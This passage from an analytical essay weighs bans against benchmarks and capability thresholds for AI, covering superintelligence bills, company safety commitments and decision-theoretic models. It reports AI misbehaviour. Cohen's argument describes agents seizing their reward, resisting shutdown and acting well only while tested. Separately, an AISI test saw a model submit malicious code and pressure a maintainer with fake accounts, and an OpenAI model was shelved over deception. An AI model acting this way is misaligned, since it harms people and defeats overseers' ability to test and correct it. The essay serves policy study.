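Testers could compare the agent's conduct, instead of its skill, with a human's by measuring whether it lies or disobeys less often than an employee would. But a dishonest employee can't copy himself onto thousands of computers, and he depends on colleagues who may refuse to help. An agent that betrayed its employer half as often as people do could still cause far more harm, because one betrayal might be irreversible. Some of the proposed bans would also make a system illegal because it matches or outperforms people.

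### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

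The first signatories had widely differing political views. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, put the opposition at 95 percent. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who liked the current lack of regulation, but many of the people he counted may want rules without wanting a ban.

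Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It is a provisional ban and, unlike the Illinois therapy act, sets conditions for lifting it. But the signatories do not say who would declare a consensus, how many dissenting scientists would prevent one, or whether the buy-in must come from one country or all of them.

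The two conditions also rest on different reasons. The demand for scientific consensus would no longer apply if researchers solved the control problem. The demand for public buy-in would remain, because voters could reject a superintelligence that every expert considered safe. They might not want machines to take over most human work or most important decisions. In November 2026, AI leaders were divided over letting machines make such decisions. Some signatories go further. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building superintelligence immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, so proof of its safety would not settle his objections.

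Other groups have since taken up the idea. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of religious organisations and trade unions, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the original statement's two conditions with one change. It requires scientists to agree that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, while the original requires them to agree that developers *will* do so. The original is much stricter, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

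### Bills in Washington and London

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules.

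According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would create a new cabinet department to monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face dissolution. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also forbid systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

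Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill still had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* details how a criminal ban might work. Anyone who intentionally developed a superintelligence, or recklessly disregarded the risk of developing one, could face up to life in prison. Companies could be fined 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. Developers could not argue in their defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or that it followed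 a voluntary safety code.

The draft also restricts steps toward superintelligence. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in four abilities of AI systems: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Anyone whose work produced such an improvement would be presumed to have created a substantial risk. Automating AI research would be a crime if the AI set its own direction, but the ban would let a company use AI for research if a person approved the goals and methods before each important stage.

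Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Parliament was due to debate the bill again on 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a more modest measure, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

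*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is the most detailed international plan. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from developing it. Member countries could run some less dangerous AI projects under international supervision, and only they could own the chips that might otherwise lead to superintelligence. The treaty is meant to be stronger than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to contain weapons that already exist, on the view that even one superintelligence anywhere, including one built by accident, would be too many.

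### The argument that some agents can't be tested

The best-known academic case for a ban appeared in *Science* in April 2024. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield were co-authors. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm that makes plans and prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The argument has four premises:

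1. A very capable agent of this kind has an incentive to remove people's control over it.
2. It may be able to succeed.
3. No safe test can reliably show whether it would try.
4. Nobody should build a system whose safety they can't check if its failure could be a catastrophe for everyone.

Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy's podcast why an AI agent could have an incentive to seize control of its own reward. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for good results. An agent that is good at maximising reward can earn it by doing what people want, but people may withhold it later. If the agent could seize control of the reward, it could set it to the maximum, and the main remaining risk would be that somebody might interrupt. That risk never quite reaches zero, so the agent always has a reason to use more energy to reduce it. Cohen thinks human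 extinction would be a likely side effect.

This reasoning assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, seeks out information when doing so is worthwhile, and hasn't ruled out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it. Critics dispute the assumption that a trained agent wants reward at all. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes the agent's habits, and that the finished agent may care about other things, much as people shaped by pleasure do not all want a life of artificial pleasure. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse such a life and that nobody knows the brain well enough to explain why. But Turner's point only partly removes the danger, because an agent with some other long-term goal would still do better at it if nobody could switch it off. The *Science* paper therefore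 extends the argument to long-term planners in general.

In 2024 Cohen considered systems that imitate people much safer than strong reinforcement learners, because a better imitation of a person behaves more like a person. He took some comfort from the fact that chatbots got most of their ability from imitating human writing. Developers have since made far heavier use of reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length and act by themselves, so there is now less reason for that comfort.

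Whether the agent could succeed depends on the defences around it as well as its ability. Cohen says a society might make escape harder, or might carelessly make it easy enough for a system barely cleverer than people. This is a reason to strengthen computer security whatever governments decide about a ban, but few people would want to rely on the defences alone.

The argument's most original claim is that a tester can't find out whether an agent would seize power without giving it an opportunity to do so. If the opportunity is real, the agent may succeed, and if it is fake, a clever enough agent may notice and behave well until its release. *Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* makes the related point that good behaviour in a sandbox, a closed environment where an AI can do no real harm, is weak evidence of good behaviour outside it.

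A tester could try to fool the agent with a convincing simulation. Cohen replied that this would work until an agent recognised the simulation. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that the method worked on the best agents of the day, but those results would not apply to an agent that could tell it was being tested.

Tests do sometimes reveal alarming behaviour, however. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test with internet access in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. The first result suggests that Anthropic's training had improved,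 and the second that the tests had become less informative. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone how much each contributed to the drop in attacks. Pinsent Masons lists such disclosures among the reasons financial regulators had issued warnings about frontier AI.

Researchers can also try to read an agent's goals from its internal computations, which might one day supply the evidence that a behavioural test can't. And they can measure how well an agent hacks or copies itself in an isolated environment, which tests whether it could escape but not whether it would. Capability thresholds rely on such tests, because an agent that lacks the ability to escape is safe for the moment whatever its goals are, provided it isn't hiding what it can do.

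That leaves the principle that nobody should build what they can't check. Societies do give great power to politicians and generals whom nobody has tested with a real chance to seize control, but this is a weak objection because those people grow old and need thousands of others to obey them. A fairer objection is that the principle also blocks agents that would have been harmless or, in Cohen's word, "magnificent". Cohen accepts this loss, but told Kraus that governments should relax the rules once science offers a way to build such agents safely. His ban is therefore provisional, though ending it would take a theory, or a method of inspection that the agent can't fool, rather than a good track record.

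The proposal leaves room for less risky designs. Cohen has described an agent that works in a sealed room and seeks only reward it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing by affecting the outside world. Nobody could connect it directly to the economy, which would make it awkward to use in business. In *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of answers to questions without pursuing goals of its own. A sceptical reader argued in an online discussion of the paper that a powerful system for generating hypotheses would probably form some about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could act much like goals.

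### Three million years without an accident

A regulator who distrusts such arguments might prefer to wait for a track record. Suppose the public would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year. By the rule for rare harms that gave 275 million miles for self-driving cars, a clean record would have to cover about

3 / (1 × 10⁻⁶) = 3 million system-years

before anyone could be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low. Twenty frontier systems would take 150,000 years. Ten clean years of a single system would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26 percent, and a system with a 1 percent yearly risk would get through those ten years without a catastrophe about 90 percent of the time.

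Running more copies doesn't shorten the test. If the public accepts a total risk of one in a million per year from a million copies, each copy may contribute only one in a trillion. Showing that each copy meets this limit takes three trillion copy-years, which a million copies would need three million years to complete. The calculation also treats every year as an independent trial, but copies with the same flaw would fail together, and an agent waiting for a good opportunity would have a perfect record until it found one.

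Engineers face the same difficulty with nuclear reactors. They measure how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail and combine the results to estimate the risk of a meltdown. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a neural network, so researchers can't yet calculate the safety of a very capable model from failures common enough to count.

### How a capability threshold works

AI developers already use a method that falls between a ban and a benchmark. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and defines the level at which it would be unacceptable without safeguards. It then tests each new model, usually with a margin so that the warning comes early. If a model reaches that level, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company must add safeguards before release. These may include filters that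 block dangerous answers, checks on customers and better security against theft of the model. For the most serious levels, the company may have to add safeguards before it continues development.

A machine can be used once it scores high enough on a benchmark. Under a capability threshold, however, a company avoids new duties only if its model scores low, so it has a reason to test lightly.

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set such thresholds. They also accepted a voluntary ban that depended on test results, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds.

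Two American states have since written the frameworks into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining their thresholds and safeguards. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

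SB 53 does not specify thresholds or forbid companies to cross them. A company that set a lax threshold and followed it would comply. The law usefully makes it harder for companies to mislead the public about their rules, but they still set those rules and judge whether they have followed them.

The figure of 10²⁶ operations is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing, so a fixed figure will tend to miss more of the capable models each year. *Position* (2025), a paper from IBM Research, adds that much of an agent's ability now comes from computing it does after training, while it works. It suggests that regulators look at how long a sequence of actions an agent carries out by itself.

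### What a model adds

Companies and researchers often state a threshold in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk with the model minus the risk without it. A chatbot that repeats a library book adds little risk, because anyone could have read the book. The test measures how much better a person does with AI than with ordinary tools.

The choice of tools in the comparison matters as much as the choice of driver did for cars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a novice who uses its model with one who has the tools available in 2021. A company could instead compare its model with whatever is on the market now, including its rivals' models. Suppose each of five successive models made a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the one before did. No single release would look dramatic, but a novice with the fifth model would be about two and a half times as likely to succeed as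 a novice with none. Comparing every model with the tools of the same fixed year would show this increase.

To measure marginal risk, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same tasks and let both use the internet. One group also gets the model, often with its safeguards switched off. Graders then score the results without knowing who had the model. The tasks are harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones.

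*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early OpenAI study of this kind, tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a larger gap in May 2025. Small groups wrote plans that scored 25 percent with the internet alone and 63 percent with the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it released the model under stricter safeguards.

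Good plans may not lead to good laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, with or without AI. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without it completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical one. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, which includes both no benefit and a more than doubled success rate. The trial tested models from 2025, and each new generation would need a new trial that takes months.

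Marginal risk is a sensible measure of misuse because people could misuse older tools too. It is of little use for assessing a superintelligence that escapes by itself. That would not happen without the model, so the marginal risk is the whole risk, and no group of volunteers can provide the comparison.

### What happened to company commitments in 2026

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The argument has some force, but the promise was meant for exactly the situation in which it would be hard to keep. In November, The Next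 Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited the February decision.

OpenAI gave the opposite example in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the *Wall Street Journal* had described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company can therefore hold back a product over safety even when no law requires it. But outsiders could not see how far the model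 had missed the standard, and OpenAI could have changed the standard instead. The decision was also about release, whereas the proposed bans are about whether a company may build such a model at all.

Anthropic still publishes reports on the risks of its models. In one, it concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed the report in October. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that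 Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The argument that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous weakens as models improve. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If that continues, Anthropic will soon need a different argument. METR's review is still the most encouraging of these three events for supporters of thresholds, because an outsider saw nonpublic evidence and published an unflattering opinion of it, though neither METR nor anyone else could make Anthropic stop.

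Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge supports his point. If a company won't stop alone, only a rule that also binds its competitors will make it stop.

### What exactly would be illegal

Opponents of a ban complain that nobody can say what superintelligence is, and the campaigners' own texts differ:

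| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Hardin, press release for the statement | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, bill summary | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
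| ControlAI, British bill | AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| ControlAI, kill switch amendment | AI that can compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability by itself |

The American definition is the broadest, because a system only has to match people across many tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. That term usually means AI that equals people at most intellectual work, so under the bill a prosecutor could cite his statement as evidence that the model met the definition.

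The bill's list of forbidden precursor traits reaches further. Reason points out that the list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, while the sponsors' press release says today's models can automate research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw products already on sale. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that repeatedly designs better AI.

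In Kaplow's terms, most of these definitions are standards, and a vague standard is especially harmful when the penalty is prison. Supporters could respond by using clear substitutes, as Cohen proposes, such as limits on computing power and specified tests, though he admits that such limits would catch some harmless systems. ControlAI's definition addresses the danger directly, since it depends on whether a system could overpower the state. It would be harder to apply in time, because proof that a system can defeat the police and the army may come too late to prosecute anyone.

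### Checking compliance and dealing with rivals

In one respect, a ban on superintelligence would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons. Training a frontier model takes a large supply of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which inspectors can count. ControlAI's draft would make designated suppliers of computing power record each customer's identity, usage and purpose, and would make every supplier report suspected crimes. Most of the bans that Schwab and colleagues counted had no detection method.

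Progress in software is the weak point of such a ban. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, inspectors will have to watch ten times as many data centres. Research on better algorithms doesn't need a large data centre, so inspectors can't track it by counting chips. A ban could still slow this research by making it illegal, as the British draft does for some kinds.

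The most common objection to a ban is that if one country stopped, another might carry on and gain a decisive advantage. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China. A commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI answers that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so Britain should ban it at home and then build a coalition.

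The two sides mainly disagree about whether a superintelligence would obey its maker. If governments expect it to obey, each gains by building it first whatever the others do, so a ban would need strict inspection to last. If they expect it to escape their control, none gains by building it first, and enforcement mostly has to catch accidents and reckless companies. Governments that are unsure will be tempted to race, especially if each suspects the other of being more confident of keeping control. Shared evidence about control is therefore valuable even to governments that distrust each other. In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for something close to this, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

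A ban in one country could still do some good if that country leads in AI. A slower American industry would give other countries time to catch up, but it would also leave them fewer American advances to copy. The American bill would start with a domestic ban and require the government to pursue agreements abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

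### What a ban would give up

Superintelligence might cure diseases that people would otherwise suffer for decades. Supporters of the October statement reply that narrower, controllable tools would bring most of these benefits. Such tools may be enough for predicting the shape of proteins. It is less clear that they could replace a general-purpose agent that runs a whole research programme, which is the kind of AI that could do most for medicine and that Cohen wants to restrict.

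The case for delaying superintelligence depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the risk is substantial and that a year of safety research would noticeably reduce it should accept the delay.

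Under the same assumptions, the loss grows to about 9 percent of the present population after 25 years, so a long ban needs a much larger reduction in risk to justify it. This favours the October statement, which would let superintelligence proceed once its two conditions were met, over the permanent ban that Sanders proposes. Sanders could reply that a legislature can repeal a permanent law when the evidence changes, but nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped.

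## Criteria that could decide which rule applies

In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019), the law professor Simon Chesterman distinguished three kinds of concern about autonomous machines, each from a different field. Driverless cars raise practical questions about managing risk. Hardly anyone disputes the goal of fewer crashes, so he calls the approach to them utilitarian. Autonomous weapons raise the moral question of whether machines should decide to use force at all. He calls that approach deontic, meaning that it concerns duties instead of results. Automated decisions by public authorities raise a question of legitimacy, because a government must have the right to use its power as well as use it accurately.

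Two of Chesterman's examples show why it matters whether people object to a system's errors or to a machine making the decision at all. Australia's "Robo-debt" programme, which began in 2015, applied an incomplete version of the welfare rules and wrongly sent debt notices to about one in five people, a problem that better software would have fixed. In 2018 an English taxpayer challenged a computer-generated notice, and the judge held that the statute required a decision by "a real 'flesh and blood' officer", so a more accurate computer would not have helped the tax authority.

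Chesterman doesn't turn this into a rule that assigns benchmarks to practical objections, bans to moral ones and human-oversight requirements to questions of legitimacy. He says he isn't trying to reconcile the three debates, and he deals only with AI built for specific tasks. Such a rule would not fit superintelligence, because its critics want a ban even though the main objection to it is practical (it might kill everyone).

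The table compares the six cases on seven features that could determine which rule applies. The entries are judgements, and a few could reasonably be reversed.

| Case and usual rule | Human comparator | Harm countable | Harm reversible | Where the wrong lies | Those exposed can refuse | Someone answerable | Ban checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars (benchmark) | Yes | Yes | Deaths no | Outcome | Passengers yes, pedestrians no | Yes, where law names a company | Yes |
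| Medical AI (mixed) | Yes | Partly | Often | Mostly outcome | Usually | Yes | For products sold openly |
| Emotion and face recognition (ban with exceptions) | Yes | Errors yes, lost privacy no | Partly | Both | No | Yes | Partly |
| Machine judges (ban on final decisions) | Yes | For bail, hardly for other rulings | Partly, on appeal | Mostly who decides | Rarely | Yes, if a judge signs | Partly |
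| Autonomous weapons (partial ban proposed) | Barely measured | In principle | No | Both | No | Only if law names someone | Hardly |
| Superintelligence (ban proposed) | None | Not in advance | No | Mostly outcome | No | Not after a catastrophe | Partly, by counting chips |

### Testing each criterion

The rules in the first column are only a provisional test of the criteria, since lawmakers may have chosen badly. But if a criterion contradicts a rule that few people question, such as the benchmark for cars, the criterion is probably wrong.

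Lawmakers could judge AI against human performance wherever people already do the same job, and ban it elsewhere. This rule gives the expected answer for cars, prescription renewals and superintelligence, but not for emotion recognition. Managers guess at their employees' feelings every day, and researchers could test software against them, yet the EU bans the software at work. The lack of a human comparison isn't much of a reason for a ban either. People can hardly predict a protein's shape unaided, and nobody wants to forbid software that does it. A regulator can set a fixed target instead, as the FDA did for the eye test.

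Whether harm can be counted is a better guide, because a benchmark can't work without a count. But officials can also ban something whose harm they can count. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge*, and the FDA later banned powdered gloves because of the risk of illness or injury. Among the six cases, this criterion fails for bail. Missed court dates are about as easy to count as crashes, and an algorithm could apparently reduce them, but China's rule would still reserve the decision for a judge.

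How much harm an AI system can do before somebody stops it is a more useful criterion than whether its mistakes can be undone. Many people would ban machines whose mistakes are irreversible. That rule would ban AI weapons and superintelligence, as their critics want, but it would also ban driverless cars, because a crash can kill a passenger. Unlike with a superintelligence, officials can step in after a driverless car crash to prevent further deaths. California, for example, took Waymo's cars off its freeways six days after the first of November's incidents.

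The fourth criterion, whether the wrong lies in the outcome or in who decides, is close to Chesterman's distinction. It explains bans on principle well, because if a use would wrong someone even with perfect results, no performance score can justify it. But an objection about outcomes can support either rule. People who fear superintelligence mostly fear a bad outcome, yet they prefer a ban because there might be no chance to recover from the first one.

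One possible criterion is whether people can refuse the AI. It separates a patient who accepts an AI prescription refill from a worker whose employer uses AI to read her face. But it would wrongly favor banning driverless cars, because pedestrians cannot refuse them. Chesterman describes how an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg had never agreed to take part in a test, but she had never agreed to share the road with human drivers either. A ban on driverless cars would not have given pedestrians a choice, and it could leave them with more dangerous traffic. The ability to refuse is more useful for deciding how strict a rule should be. Where people can easily say no, disclosure and consent may be enough.

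A lack of accountability is a good reason to withhold permission for an AI system until the law makes someone responsible for the harm it causes. It justifies a lasting ban only where making someone responsible would achieve nothing, as after a catastrophe that left no courts to punish a company and no victims to compensate. Companies are responsible for self-driving cars because of a law, while it is unclear who is responsible for autonomous weapons. A treaty could remove that difference by making someone responsible for the weapons, but people who think no machine should choose whom to kill would object as strongly as before.

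The last criterion, enforceability, would reverse the rules for the two clearest cases, because police could easily enforce a ban on driverless taxis but could hardly check a software setting inside a drone. Whether a use deserves a ban doesn't depend on whether inspectors can check compliance, though that affects how much good the ban will do.

Each criterion puts at least one case under the wrong rule, so a legislator has to combine them. When the objection is about outcomes and nobody is sure how safe the machine is, a short calculation can help the legislator choose between the rules.

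### When uncertain safety justifies a ban

Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe. If it is safe, permitting it gains *G* compared with banning it. If it is unsafe, permitting it loses *L* before someone withdraws it. Both figures are relative to what happens under the ban, so they already allow for the mistakes people make when they keep the job. The expected value of permission is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

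while the ban, as the baseline, scores zero. The two options are equal when (1 − *p*)*G* = *pL*, which gives

*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A ban is better if the probability that the system is unsafe exceeds this figure. Two illustrations with invented numbers show how much the answer can vary:

- **Illustration 1, a harm that officials can stop.** A safe system would save 100 lives, and an unsafe one would cost 20 before its withdrawal. The break-even probability is 100/120, or 83 percent, so a regulator should permit the system even if it is probably unsafe.
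- **Illustration 2, a harm that nobody can stop.** A safe system would again save 100 lives, but an unsafe one would cost a million. The break-even probability is 100/1,000,100, or about 0.01 percent, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is ten times too high.

Doctors use the same algebra when they aren't sure that a patient has a disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 10 percent. The rule for machines replaces "has the disease" with "is safe".

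The researchers tested the idea on 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, using written cases of a blood clot in the lung and of leukaemia. As the formula predicts, fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. But a model that also allowed for intuition and regret predicted their choices better. Legislators probably also feel more regret over a death caused by a machine than over one that a banned machine would have prevented, because reporters can name only the first victim.

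### Early detection and gradual release

A regulator has little control over how dangerous a system turns out to be, but it can often reduce *L* by noticing the danger sooner. Suppose the unsafe system in the first illustration kills 20 people a month while it is in use.

| Time until withdrawal | Lives lost (*L*) | Ban is better if probability of being unsafe exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 83% |
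| 1 year | 240 | 29% |
| 5 years | 1,200 | 8% |

Early detection of harm is a reason to judge an AI system against human performance rather than ban it, and a legislature that funds monitoring can justify accepting more risk. The visibility of the harm also matters. Somebody usually reports a serious crash within hours, but a therapy chatbot that left some of its users slightly worse off might go unnoticed for years, because nobody knows how they would have fared without it. The chatbot could do more total harm than a more dangerous machine whose victims are easy to see.

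The break-even rule treats the choice as final, but regulators can learn and change their minds. The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), modelled this with two periods. Adopting AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, and a harmful system also causes damage *d*. His *b* corresponds to *G* and his *d* − *b* to *L*, so the threshold for a single decision is *b*/*d*. If using the system reveals whether it is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it, the threshold rises to

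(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*),

where δ is the weight given to the second period. (His proposition prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the equation in his proof gives a plus.) With *b* = 100, *d* = 200 and δ = 0.9, the regulator should accept a 66 percent chance of harm instead of 50 percent. A harmful system costs one period's losses, while a safe one keeps paying.

If nobody can withdraw the system, caution becomes more valuable. With the same numbers, the regulator should allow full adoption at once only if the chance of harm is below about 34 percent. As the chance of harm rises from 34 to 50 percent, the best starting scale falls from full adoption to about half. The regulator should then expand to full use if no harm appears.

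Gans assumes that wider use makes harm easier to notice. This would not hold for an AI agent that behaved well until it had a chance to escape. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume instead that society learns about the risks over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They find that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

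*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, proposes an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The paper assumes that the company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. Such a company is at least as willing to take risks as the public, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, its caution benefits the public too. The paper proves that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows, and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the limit later.

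Utah's prescribing pilot, with its first 250 patients and next 1,000, is a rough version of a speed limit. For a technology that nobody can withdraw, such a limit is a middle option between a ban and unrestricted release. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

None of these models can supply the numbers, and people disagree enormously about them for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Launching it would then either add 1,360 years or lose 40, so it would raise a person's life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

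Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and anyone who also counts the loss of all future generations would usually accept far less risk. The 97 percent figure also comes from comparing launching at once with never launching. When he assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, waiting is often the better choice in his models, usually for less than a decade. The break-even rule therefore can't settle the argument over superintelligence, but applying it requires each side to state how large a gain it expects and whose losses it counts.

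### Wrongs that are not losses

When the Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested on the underground, they had identified him correctly. Under the break-even rule, his arrest would count as no loss, even though a court found that Russia had violated his rights.

Ahn keeps such rights out of the total. If a legislator assigned a value to a violation and added it to *L*, a large enough gain would always outweigh it, which someone who believes in the right denies.

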